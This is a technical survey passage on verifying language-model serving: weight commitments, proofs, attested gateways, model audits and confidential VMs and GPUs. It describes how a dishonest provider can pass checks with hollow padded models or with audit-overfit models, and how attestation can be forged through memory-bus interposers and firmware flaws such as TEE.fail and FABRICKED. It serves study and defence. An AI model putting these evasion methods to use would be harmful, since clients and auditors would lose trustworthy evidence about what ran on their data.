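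Song's commitment has no separate entry for adapters or software version. Adapters would have to appear in the weights and the computation graph. Instead of a software version, Song uses the rounding contract, which limits how far each operation may stray from the exact result. The provider can then update its GPU code without a new commitment as long as the results stay within those limits. A bug like the one that disrupted Anthropic's shortlist of candidate tokens would break the committed sampling rule. But Song's default threshold accepts responses in which fewer than half of the tokens break the rule, so a bug that affected only some tokens could go unnoticed.

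Hidden prompts change more often than weights, so Song lets the provider replace $C_{\text{cfg}}$ and keep the other two roots. Clients see that the identifier has changed but not what the new prompt contains. Song also pads the prompt to a fixed length to hide its size. In Solberg, the client tokenizes the text itself, must see the whole sequence, and rejects any proof for a sequence with a hidden beginning. This is simpler and the client learns more, but a provider that wants to keep its system prompt secret can't use it.

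Song has the client send a fresh random number of at least 128 bits with each request, since the provider could otherwise return an old answer with its old proof. The server adds its own random number, and Song doesn't claim to stop a provider from trying several until the sampler produces an answer the provider likes. In Solberg's design, the seed for the random draws is a hash of the client's number, the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding settings, so the server has nothing to vary. The server can still refuse requests until a client sends a number that suits it, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

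Solberg also includes the stop rule in the statement each proof covers. If the first 500 tokens of an answer follow from the model, so do the first 50, so without the stop rule a provider could cut the answer off after 50 tokens and still supply a valid proof.

### Choices that come after publication

A gateway chooses the provider, the model and the price while a request is in progress, so no identifier published in advance can cover these choices. Wang and Tian run the gateway's sensitive part in trusted hardware, which can report a hash of the loaded program, but this hash is the same whichever provider the program then selects. Available providers and prices change more often than code, so writing them into the program would give clients a new hash to approve at every change.

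Wang and Tian instead let the client send a *request contract* over an encrypted channel to the program:

$$C = (R_0, R, F, k, h_\Pi).$$

The set $R$ contains the permitted routes, each of which names a provider, a model, an account and a network endpoint. $R_0$ contains the routes the gateway may start with. $F$ lists the permitted fallbacks and the failures that allow each one, $k$ is the largest number of attempts, and $h_\Pi$ is a hash of the price list. The gateway's operator signs a policy in the same format. The program keeps only what both documents permit, so the operator can narrow the client's choices but can't widen them. The program refuses the request if the price lists differ.

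Suppose the hospital wants provider A and accepts provider B only after a temporary failure at A, such as a timeout. Wang and Tian's example has five possible histories:

| What happened | Client's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | Accept | A is a permitted start |
| A timed out, then B succeeded | Accept | The contract allows B after a timeout at A |
| B succeeded at once | Reject | B is not a permitted start |
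| A failed permanently, then B succeeded | Reject | The contract allows B only after a temporary failure |
| A timed out, then B's model answered from another endpoint | Reject | The endpoint does not match the route |

The third and fourth histories would also pass a check against a simple list of approved providers, because they involve only A and B. When the answer is complete, the program signs a receipt with the full history, the token counts, the charge and a hash of the answer. The client checks all of these against its own copy of the contract and the text it received.

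The second row has a loophole. The operator controls the network around the trusted hardware, so it can delay the connection to A until it times out and then legitimately use a cheaper B. Wang and Tian concede that delay can trigger a permitted fallback but can't create a new one. A hospital that worries about this should permit no fallback, or at least monitor how often its receipts record timeouts.

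The charge has a similar limit. The program counts the uncached input tokens $u$, the cached input tokens $v$ and the output tokens $w$, and applies a price per million tokens to each:

$$\text{charge} = \frac{u\,p_u + v\,p_v + w\,p_w}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Suppose the prices per million tokens are $3 for uncached input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. A 4,000-token note, with 3,000 of those tokens cached, and a 500-token answer then cost 1.14 cents in total. The receipt proves that the gateway calculated this correctly, but the provider reports the token counts and could inflate them. The receipt also does not show which weights ran behind the provider's endpoint, because it records only the model name in the request. The hospital therefore still needs the provider's commitment to the weights and some proof that the provider used them.

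In Wang and Tian's tests on one computer without trusted hardware, the mechanism added 0.44 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile latency of an ordinary gateway and reduced peak throughput from 13,500 to 10,650 requests per second. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a form of trusted hardware, they completed 30 live requests, each with only one permitted route. They tested fallbacks only against simulated providers.

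### Valid proofs for hollow models

Even a complete commitment leaves open whether the committed model is any good. Besides the padding with layers of zeros, *Hollow-LLM Attack* describes a way to make a small model look wider. Suppose the small model works with vectors $x$ of width $d$ and the provider declares a width of $md$. It replaces each vector with $m$ copies, $Rx = (x, \dots, x)$. The normalization step in each layer subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and copying changes neither, so

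$$\mathrm{LN}(Rx) = R\,\mathrm{LN}(x).$$

The large weight matrices contain copies of the small ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each copy of the vector goes through the small model's calculation separately. The last matrix, $D' = [D\ 0 \cdots 0]$, uses only the first copy, so the token scores are identical to the small model's. The provider runs the small model once and fills in the other copies only if somebody asks for a proof.

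The experiment passed off a model with 6 layers and width 512 as one with 12 layers and width 1,024. An honest model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long as the small one to process the prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate each token, so the cheating provider avoided that extra computation. Neither proving time nor proof size revealed the substitution. The cheating provider's proof took 4.81 times as long to produce as a proof for the small model, compared with 4.74 times for the honest large model, and both proofs were 88.3 kilobytes. Because proving takes far more computation than serving, the attack is worthwhile only if the provider has to prove just a few answers, on request.

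The width trick fails if the model gets its position information from a fixed formula that depends on the width, as early transformers did, and the verifier computes that information itself. Adding empty layers still works in that case. Neither trick works on open models, because anyone can compare the committed weights with the published ones.

The paper considers three fixes. The provider could prove that its matrices are not empty, but this adds a proof for every matrix, and an attacker can probably find other weights that pass the test and still allow a shortcut. Auditors could send hard prompts, or switch off parts of the model to see whether the answers change, which would make cheating riskier but not rule it out. Trusted hardware could run the declared computation in full, so the provider would have to multiply all the zeros and would save nothing. The client would still get the small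 model's answers, however.

The reviewers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, who accepted the paper, doubted that providers have much reason to exaggerate a model's size. They argued that customers judge a model by its answers, so they would notice a large exaggeration, and a small one would earn the provider little. This objection is convincing for customers who test what they buy, but weaker where price or regulation depends on the declared size, or where customers treat the proof as a substitute for testing. The glossary of Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, already misdescribes these proofs as certificates of a model's size and parameters.

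### Weights outside the permitted range

A closed model can also break a proof system's arithmetic. Solberg's proofs calculate modulo the prime $p = 2{,}130{,}706{,}433$, where 5 and $p + 5$ are equal. The proofs are sound only if no intermediate sum reaches $p$. With weights and inputs between $-127$ and $127$, a sum of $2^{15}$ products stays below $2^{29}$, and so below $p$. But a provider that commits to much larger weights could push sums past $p$ and prove an answer that the model would not produce in ordinary integer arithmetic.

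Solberg's soundness theorem therefore assumes that every committed weight is in range. Anyone can check this for an open model when recomputing the commitment. For a closed model, Solberg proposes a range proof once per release, but the system doesn't have one yet. Song's one-time setup proof already shows that every stored value is legal in its declared format and that the decoded integers stay below a fixed bound. That proof wouldn't catch a hollow model, since zero is a legal value in every format.

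### Audits of the committed model

Where the size of the committed weights proves little, an auditor can test the model's quality instead. In the audits that Luck and colleagues study, the owner commits to a secret model and proves in zero knowledge that it passes a test, for example 95% accuracy on a given dataset. Customers later get proofs that the same committed model handled their cases. All of these proofs can be valid for a terrible model if the owner saw the test data before committing.

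In one example, an insurer wants to save money by denying claims. It takes the audit records with their correct labels and, for each record, adds near-copies with one feature shifted slightly up or down, all labeled "deny". It then trains an ordinary decision tree on this data until every leaf contains a single label. The tree approves a claim only if it lies within a tiny distance of an approved audit record, and denies everything else. The insurer trained the tree correctly, so it can also prove that it did. In one experiment, such a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. In a fairness version, the gap between men and women was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 in use.

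Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't help, because the owner can add more copies of the audit records until a standard statistical test finds no difference. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes. They found that three were open to attack and that three more become vulnerable if the audit uses a public dataset, as the papers on those three suggest. Most of the experiments used decision trees on tables of personal data, with preliminary results for neural networks, so they don't measure how well the attack works on language models. The same logic applies, however, since a provider could train a language model on a public benchmark, commit to the model and prove an excellent score.

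The proposed repair is to reverse the order. The owner commits first, the auditor then draws $n$ fresh test cases, and the owner proves the result on those. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is $t$, and the auditor accepts a measured error of up to $t + \delta$. A model with a true error above $t + 2\delta$ then passes with a probability of at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 cases, the chance that the measured error differs from the true error by more than $\delta = 0.02$ is below 0.001. If $t$ is 5%, the auditor accepts a measured error of up to 7% and can be confident the true error is at most 9%. Halving $\delta$ takes four times as many cases. The auditor can't reuse cases the owner has seen, and the result covers only data like the auditor's sample. The method doesn't extend to certifying the privacy of training data, because the owner chooses that data and can weaken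 the protection by including some records several times.

A fresh test of this kind is more useful against a hollow model than a proof about the model's size. The test would expose a small model that performs worse than advertised, and a customer has little reason to complain about one that performs as advertised at the same price.

A commitment and an attested gateway add these rows to the guarantee matrix:

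| Construction | Prompt and output confidentiality | Weight confidentiality | Right model and configuration | Correct computation | Who can check, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salted commitment to weights and configuration, without a proof for each answer | None | Malicious outsider; relies on the hash function and secret salts; leaks every part opened in public. Against host: none | None for a single answer; fixes the model that later evidence must match, relying on the hash function and an independent test of the weights | None | Anyone can see when the commitment changes; nobody can link an answer to it without further evidence |
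| Attested gateway with a request contract | Malicious gateway operator; relies on trusted hardware and encrypted channels; leaks route, token counts, charge, timing and hashes that confirm guesses. Against the model's provider: none | Not applicable, because the gateway does not hold the weights | Malicious gateway operator; relies on trusted hardware; covers the provider, endpoint and model name; the operator can force a permitted fallback. Against the model's provider: none | None; shows only that the gateway delivered the provider's answer unchanged | The client, after the answer ends |

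## Confidential virtual machines and GPUs: isolation and attestation

The attested gateway relies on trusted hardware for every protection in its row. It is a small program that forwards requests, so a sealed area on one server is enough. A language model also needs a GPU, so the sealed area must cover two chips, usually from different companies, and the connection between them. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs require a *confidential virtual machine* (VM), whose memory the hypervisor can't read. Intel provides these VMs through TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD through SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging).

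Suppose the hospital's provider runs its tokenizer, serving program and model in such a VM, on a machine rented from the cloud company. RFC 9334, from the internet standards body IETF, divides attestation into three main roles. The *attester* produces signed evidence about itself, the *verifier* compares the evidence with reference values, and the *relying party* acts on the result. Here the attester is the VM with its GPU. The relying parties are the model owner, who must decide whether to release the key to the weights, and the hospital, which must decide whether to send the note.

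### Starting the virtual machine

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how a confidential VM starts on AMD's chips. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the chip, generates a random key for each VM and loads it into the memory controller over a connection the hypervisor can't reach. The controller encrypts data on its way to main memory and decrypts it on the way back. A cloud administrator who dumps main memory gets ciphertext, but the data is unencrypted inside the chip.

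Encryption alone doesn't stop the hypervisor from tampering, because the hypervisor still chooses which physical page each address in the VM maps to. It could replace a page with an older copy, and the VM would compute on stale data. To prevent this, SEV-SNP keeps a table of which VM owns each 4-kilobyte page and the address where it belongs. Suppose the hospital's note is at address $A$ and the hypervisor points $A$ to a different page. It has to register that page in the table, and the hardware then marks the page as not yet accepted by the VM, so the next read at $A$ fails. Since the VM had already accepted a page for $A$, its operating system can tell that something is wrong and should shut down. If it accepted the new page instead, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages at will.

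This step requires trust in AMD's silicon, firmware and key management, and in the VM's own operating system. It also requires some trust in the cloud company. Asad and colleagues assume that the company may attack through the hypervisor but won't physically attack the machines, even though researchers have shown that tapping the memory bus is practical.

Intel's TDX has a similar boundary. Chrapek and colleagues point out that its users must trust the VM's entire operating system and services. SGX, an older Intel design, protects a single program and a small supporting library, so users have less to trust, but complex AI software is much harder to run in it.

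### Measuring the software

While the VM loads, the secure processor computes the *measurement*, a hash that accumulates page by page:

$$D_i = \mathrm{SHA384}\big(D_{i-1},\ \mathrm{SHA384}(P_i),\ a_i,\ t_i,\ v_i\big).$$

$P_i$ is the content of page $i$, $a_i$ its address, $t_i$ its type and $v_i$ its access permissions. The formula omits the content for a few special page types. Because each value includes the one before it, changing a byte, an address or the loading order changes the final measurement.

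A typical launch measures the firmware, the operating system kernel and its settings, a small start-up file system and the processor's initial state, but not anything the VM loads later from disk or the network. Model weights normally arrive that way, so two VMs with the same measurement could run different models. Asad and colleagues mention a chain that can close this gap, in which the kernel checks every block of the file system against a root hash. If the measured settings contain the root hash and the file system contains the weights, template and sampler settings, the measurement fixes all of them. Alternatively, the measured program could hash the weights as it loads them and compare the result with the provider's published commitment.

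The verifier must know the correct measurement beforehand. Anyone with the source code can compute it, but only if the build produces the same bytes every time. A timestamp in one file is enough to prevent that. For closed software, the hospital must accept the value the provider or an auditor publishes, though a public log can at least show that every client received the same value.

AMD also lets the owner of the software sign the expected measurement in advance, so that the secure processor launches only software that matches it. A verifier can then check who signed instead of keeping a list of approved measurements. This is convenient when the software changes often, but the holder of the signing key can approve any future version, including one that copies prompts.

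### Bringing in the GPU

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study led by IBM Research, examined how NVIDIA's H100 enters confidential mode. The H100 is from the Hopper generation, the first with this feature. The mode takes effect when the GPU resets. The GPU's security processors then start in sequence, and each runs only firmware with a valid signature. NVIDIA's driver inside the VM negotiates a secret with the GPU, and they derive 44 keys from it for different channels, directions and privilege levels.

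A firewall now blocks the host from accessing the protected part of GPU memory and most control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by trying to read all of the roughly four million register positions from the host. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned values, compared with 1,042 positions (about 0.02%) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what these 1,042 registers contain or why they remain accessible.

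This design requires trust in NVIDIA, for the GPU's hardware and firmware, and in whoever built the VM, because the VM holds the keys and can reconfigure the GPU. An attacker who takes over the VM therefore also gains access to what is on the GPU.

### Checking both reports

The VM can now request an attestation report from the AMD Secure Processor. The report is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, the VM's security settings, the firmware versions and 64 bytes that the VM chooses. The processor signs it with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip and from the firmware version, so the key changes after a firmware update.

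The verifier downloads the certificates for that chip and follows them up to AMD's root certificate. It needs its own copy of the root, since an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a false one. It then checks that AMD hasn't revoked any of the certificates and that the report's signature is valid. A valid signature shows only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report, and the chip would also sign a report for a hostile program. The verifier must also check that the measurement is the expected one, that debugging is off and that the firmware is recent enough.

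The GPU's report contains 64 records with hashes of its firmware and settings. The verifier compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version. In the setup that Gu and colleagues studied, the verifier runs inside the VM. The hospital can rely on its result only after checking the CPU's report, because only the CPU's measurement shows that the verifier is genuine.

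NVIDIA also offers a remote service that verifies the CPU and GPU evidence together. When this service is used, the same company makes the GPU, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and judges the result. An independent verifier could take over only the last task.

All of this assumes that the secrets fused into the chip remain confidential. Researchers have extracted from first-generation SEV-SNP chips the root secret used to derive the signing keys, which let them forge attestation reports.

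### Releasing the key to the weights

The weights are stored encrypted on the provider's disk. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the VM gets the key to decrypt them. A program inside the VM contacts a *key broker*, an outside service that holds the key. The broker releases the key into protected memory only after the attestation evidence passes verification. In RFC 9334's terms, the broker is the relying party, acting for the model owner.

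The model owner has to trust whoever runs the broker, so letting the provider run it leaves the owner with no protection against the provider. The owner must also approve only software that won't copy the weights elsewhere. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests. The broker can't take back a key it has released. If someone finds a serious bug in the serving program a week later, the owner can refuse the key to new VMs, but the running ones already have it.

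This release doesn't settle anything for the hospital. The model owner may have approved software that protects the weights perfectly and stores every prompt.

### From the client's key to the answer

The hospital therefore needs its own report, and needs to know that its connection ends inside the VM that the report describes. Otherwise the cloud company could start a genuine confidential VM, pass that VM's report to the hospital and receive the note on an ordinary server.

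The 64 bytes that the VM chooses prevent this. The VM generates a fresh TLS key pair and puts a hash of the public key $pk$ into the report, together with a random number $n$ that the hospital has just sent:

$$\text{report data} = \mathrm{SHA512}(pk \,\|\, n).$$

The hospital recomputes the hash. The number $n$ shows that the report is new, and $pk$ identifies the key the VM holds, so the provider's front-end server can forward the connection but can't read it. This assumes that the measured software created the private key inside the VM and never exports it. An attacker who breaks into the VM before it requests the report could substitute their own key.

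When the encrypted note arrives, the VM decrypts it, applies the template and converts it to tokens. The GPU can't read the VM's private memory, so the VM encrypts the tokens again with a key it shares with the GPU and places them in a *staging buffer*, ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its protected memory, where the model runs on unencrypted data as in any other service. The answer returns to the VM the same way and leaves it encrypted with TLS.

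### Why a report doesn't cover behavior

The measurement identifies the software that was loaded but does not show whether that software is safe or correct. If the provider's serving program writes every prompt to an outside log, its measurement is still valid, and the hospital could discover the log only by having someone read the code. If an attacker later sends a malformed request that exploits a bug in the program, the measurement stays the same because the secure processor computed it at launch. The measurement also would not have revealed a compiler bug like the one in Anthropic's service, since the faulty program was the one the company intended to run.

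The hardware separates the VM from the host, but it doesn't separate clients whose requests run inside the same VM. A co-tenant can still time replies to find out what is in the shared cache. NVIDIA lists vulnerable applications and a host that switches the machine off among the risks its design doesn't cover.

Asad and colleagues exclude side channels too. The hypervisor can still see which pages the VM uses and when it pauses. On older AMD chips it can also see the ciphertext change. Encrypting the same data at the same address on these chips always gives the same ciphertext, and attackers have exploited this. Newer chips can hide the ciphertext from the host, and the attestation report shows whether that protection is on.

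### What Hopper and Blackwell encrypt

Blackwell is the generation after Hopper and includes the B100, B200 and B300. The two generations protect different parts of the path:

| Part | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted, still through a staging buffer in the software studied so far |
| GPU memory | Not encrypted; a firewall keeps the host out | Encrypted according to Chrapek and colleagues, who did not test it |
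| NVLink connections between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs according to NVIDIA |

The links between GPUs matter most for large models, which are split across several GPUs that exchange intermediate vectors during the calculation. Attackers have already recovered a medical prompt from such vectors. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode can attach several H100s to one confidential VM, but Gu and colleagues report that it leaves the traffic between the GPUs readable for speed. A hospital whose provider uses this mode has to trust everyone with physical access to those connections. H100s can also exchange encrypted data through the host, but much more slowly.

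Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found indirect evidence that Blackwell does encrypt these links. With confidential mode on, bandwidth between four B200s fell by 11% to 18%, and the latency of a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

The evidence for memory encryption is weaker. Chrapek and colleagues expected it to slow Blackwell noticeably, but Asad and Grunseid measured almost no slowdown in the GPU's own calculations. That result is consistent with either encryption that adds very little overhead or no encryption. NVIDIA's article describes confidential Hopper and Blackwell systems as "memory-encrypted", but this may refer to the CPU's memory. Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted matters only against an attacker who can open the GPU package and probe the memory inside. Gu and colleagues exclude this attack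 from their threat model because they consider it difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

### What outsiders could establish

NVIDIA keeps most of the design secret, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it. They added logging to the open-source parts of the driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their machine had eight H100s and AMD processors with SEV-SNP, but its software allowed only one GPU per confidential VM, so they couldn't test several GPUs together. They couldn't even determine which of the GPU's security processors signs the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk and its patents name different ones.

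They found six paths for data between VM and GPU. On the path for management commands, the driver encrypts the commands but not the rest of the queue that holds them. The host can locate the queue by scanning memory for a page whose first entry contains its own address. It can then track which commands are pending, and could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them by changing the queue's pointers. The driver's command to erase GPU memory is signed, but the message confirming that the GPU has finished is unprotected. A host might therefore cause the driver to treat a client's data as erased when it isn't. On another path, 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing reveals something about transfer size.

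None of these findings exposed a prompt or any weights to the host. But the study couldn't assess the sixth path, through NVIDIA's CUDA software, which carries the prompts and weights. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect the right keys, but because it is closed source, they had to mark its confidentiality and integrity as unknown. They describe their account of this path as reasoned speculation.

Asad and Grunseid's benchmark fills part of this gap for Blackwell. While 8.25 GiB moved from the GPU to the VM, they counted 17,505 calls to the decryption routine, which processed 8.44 GiB in total. So bulk data from the GPU arrives encrypted. The count doesn't cover the small control structures that start each calculation, and it can't show whether the closed software handles its keys properly.

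### What it costs

Chrapek and colleagues rented a confidential H100 from Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on it. Throughput was 4.4% to 7.5% lower than on Azure's ordinary H100 machine, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer prompts.

They also ran Llama 2 on Intel server processors without a GPU. On one processor, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5% to 10.7% compared with no virtual machine, while an ordinary virtual machine reduced it by 1.8% to 5.4%. With two processors, TDX reduced throughput by 12% to 24%, partly because the processors encrypt the data they exchange and partly because TDX ignored instructions about where to place data in memory. Confidential GPUs cost up to twice as much per token as the Intel processors when batches were small, but the difference disappeared at a batch size of 128. Intel partly funded the study and supplied hardware.

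On Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on the same machine, with eight B200s and Intel processors, and changed only the confidential settings. Most of the cost on a single GPU comes from starting calculations. Each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds, so a step in which every request in the batch gets one token takes longer by

$$\Delta t \approx k \cdot 12\ \mu\text{s},$$

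where $k$ is the number of pieces. The serving program vLLM sent about 185 pieces per step for a 9-billion-parameter model, which lengthened a step of 4.51 milliseconds by 2.28. Larger batches spread this delay over more tokens. Programs can also record a whole step and launch it at once, and in a synthetic test this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

The serving software therefore affects throughput loss more than the chip does. With the standard version of SGLang, another serving program, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 34% to 39% of its throughput because SGLang had to wait for each token to return from the GPU before scheduling the next step. With a patched version, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% with 1,024-token prompts and 256-token answers, and at most 6.5% with other lengths.

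When several GPUs share a model, the encrypted links add overhead that patches can't remove. A 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs lost about 3% with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, but 14.4% with 256-token answers. The hospital sends long notes and wants short lists, so it would lose more than the headline figure. The test closest to its workload used four GPUs, prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 256-token answers, and showed a 9% loss in a configuration that left out some optimizations.

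The encrypted path to main memory is also slow, at about 10 gigabytes per second, and extra CPU threads don't speed it up. Moving the 500 MiB cache for a 4,000-token note out of the GPU would take about 50 milliseconds. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between the GPU and the network card, which makes it harder to run prefill and token generation on separate machines.

Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company. Single runs in their tests varied by about two percentage points, and they did not measure attestation or start-up time. Their figures agree fairly well with NVIDIA's, which come from B300 GPUs with Intel TDX and patched software. NVIDIA reports that throughput on a 397-billion-parameter model fell by 1.0% to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts and by 2.0% to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but its table shows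 92.5% with 128 simultaneous short prompts.

If the hardware, firmware and measured software all work as intended, the construction has this row in the guarantee matrix:

| Construction | Prompt and output confidentiality | Weight confidentiality | Right model and configuration | Correct computation | Who can check, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential VM and GPU with attestation, as designed | Malicious host with software reach; relies on the CPU and GPU vendors, on no invasive physical attack and on measured software that doesn't leak; leaks sizes, timing, memory-access patterns and command metadata. Against provider: the same, if the client has checked that the software gives the provider no access | Malicious host; relies on the same hardware and on a key broker that releases the key only to approved software; leaks what the answers reveal. With several Hopper GPUs: none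 against someone who taps the links between them | Malicious host or provider; relies on the same hardware and on a measurement that also fixes weights and configuration. If they load unchecked after launch: none | Malicious host; relies on the same hardware and on correct measured software; no protection against bugs | The client before sending the prompt, and the model owner before releasing the key; both need vendor certificates and reference values; covers the software at launch only |

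## Attacks that broke trusted-hardware guarantees

The guarantee for confidential VMs and GPUs excludes physical attacks on the hardware. Earlier work put the cost of equipment for reading a server's memory traffic at about $170,000, which made this exclusion seem reasonable. In October 2025, researchers published an attack whose equipment cost under $1,000.

### Tapping the memory

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an *interposer*, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and its socket and exposes the signals passing through. They used second-hand parts, tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated signal recorder. The attacker must also control the host's operating system, which a provider with its own servers already does.

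The interposer captures only ciphertext, but current server chips from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, as older AMD chips did, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext. If a program's writes to an address each store one of 16 possible values, an observer who works out which ciphertext stands for which value can read every later write to that address without the encryption key. Digital signature software often handles the private key in small pieces like these, and the researchers recovered an entire key from a single signing operation.

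Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to certify all of an Intel machine's attestation reports, both for single programs (SGX) and for whole VMs (TDX). The machine was fully patched, and Intel's verification gave it the status "UpToDate". With the key, they could sign reports for software that ran without any protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack's duration at about 15 minutes. One forged report passed verification even though its measurements were nonsense.

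AMD's newest server chips hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but someone with access to the memory bus can still read it. With this protection on, researchers extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside an SEV-SNP VM. OpenSSL's code takes the same time whatever the key is, a standard defense against side channels, but this did not prevent the attack. The attack did not extract AMD's attestation key, but a VM that signs its TLS connections with OpenSSL could have its TLS key stolen this way.

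A forged CPU report undermines the GPU's protection too. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation without attacking the GPU. They presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own while a language-model service ran unprotected.

WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks slightly earlier than TEE.fail, worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap reads ciphertexts, and it produced a key for forging SGX reports in under 45 minutes. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that Battering RAM's interposer makes two addresses refer to the same memory while the machine is running, so a startup check for such duplicates misses it. TEE.fail extended the bus attack to DDR5, the memory in current TDX servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of TEE.fail being used outside the laboratory.

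### What one stolen key is worth

A stolen attestation key can expose many more patients than a single leaked prompt, because it lets any machine pass as a protected one. The key contains no patient data and can't decrypt a hospital's past requests. But a dishonest provider could buy one server, extract its key and then serve all its clients from ordinary machines with valid reports. Hospitals that checked those reports would find nothing wrong and would send their notes to machines where the provider could read them.

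The other guarantees in the row fail along with prompt confidentiality. A key broker that relies on the report would give an unprotected machine the decryption key for the weights. The provider could also report the measurement of the promised model while running a smaller one. If the smaller model saves 0.2 cents per request, as in the earlier deposit example, the savings cover the $1,000 of equipment after 500,000 requests.

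A forged report identifies the chip whose key the attacker stole. Intel can revoke that chip's certificate, but only after someone discovers the theft, which the forged reports don't reveal.

### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD both answered that such attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's earlier position on physical attacks, and AMD told the researchers it plans no mitigation.

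The vendors have a reasonable case when a large cloud company owns the building. The Ritual engineer's essay describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would need to get equipment past these, attach it to a running server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably notice. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential VMs, as saying that removing the host from the trust boundary is a bad threat model. In her view, the technology exists to make compelled disclosure of customer data too expensive.

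Many users adopt trusted hardware because they don't trust the operator. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that an AI provider knows where its confidential VMs run, but its customers have no cryptographic way to find out. In blockchain networks, operators are often anonymous and stand to gain by cheating. According to the 2025 article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, chipmakers promote the technology for servers at remote sites, where physical access is a leading threat. A security specialist quoted in the article was surprised that Intel and AMD exclude physical access from their threat models "when it's the entire point".

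The critics have the better argument in the hospital's case. If the hospital rented the machine directly from a large cloud company, it would have a contract and some assurance about the building's security. Instead, it deals with a provider that claims to rent from such a company. The attestation report looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data center or in the provider's basement.

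### A host that misleads the secure processor

The next attack falls within AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP, which explicitly treats the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware as untrusted. The attacker controls only those two components and needs no physical access to the machine.

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric, which routes each memory access to its destination. The motherboard's firmware configures part of this routing, and the AMD Secure Processor should confirm that the configuration is safe. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found that the Secure Processor never checked whether the firmware had locked the settings. A malicious host could therefore divert the Secure Processor's writes while the processor was setting up the table that records which VM owns each memory page. SEV-SNP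 then reported a successful start even though the table still held the contents the host had prepared.

The researchers then attacked a VM that had already passed attestation by switching on its debug mode, which lets the hypervisor have the VM's memory decrypted. Over 1,006 trials, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the VM couldn't detect it. They also made a modified VM report the measurement of an unmodified one, which worked every time. Every guarantee in the row failed against a malicious host with software access, the main adversary those guarantees are supposed to withstand. The researchers tested only their own motherboard, not cloud machines, partly because faulty firmware might have disabled a rented server.

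AMD accepted the finding and released new firmware for its main server lines in November and December 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10 and lists no effect on confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that reads a VM's memory. The bulletin gives the minimum firmware version for each chip series, but this protects the hospital only if its verifier rejects older versions.

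Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD published it in April 2026. The researchers informed only AMD. They note that such disclosures are awkward because cloud companies have to be told of a flaw before their customers so that they can install the fix, but in this threat model the cloud company may be the attacker.

They could not test Intel's equivalent checks, which are proprietary and undocumented. A Google Project Zero review of attacks on TDX from malicious start-up firmware found no weakness, but its reviewers also complained about missing specifications and source code.

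Fabricked is one of several recent software attacks on SEV-SNP. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the Secure Processor write values chosen by the hypervisor. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues tampered with a VM's execution through a part of the processor that manages the program stack. Shen and Qin report that AMD has patched StackWarp.

BadAML, an attack from 2025, exploits a gap in the measurement. At startup, the host gives the VM a set of tables that describe the hardware. These tables contain small programs that the VM's operating system runs with full access to memory. If the measurement omits the tables, a host can insert its own code into a VM whose report is still correct. TDX can measure the tables, but the Ritual engineer found that Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values that a client could check them against. The "correct measured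 software" in the matrix therefore has to include these tables.

### Why "proven updated" did not hold

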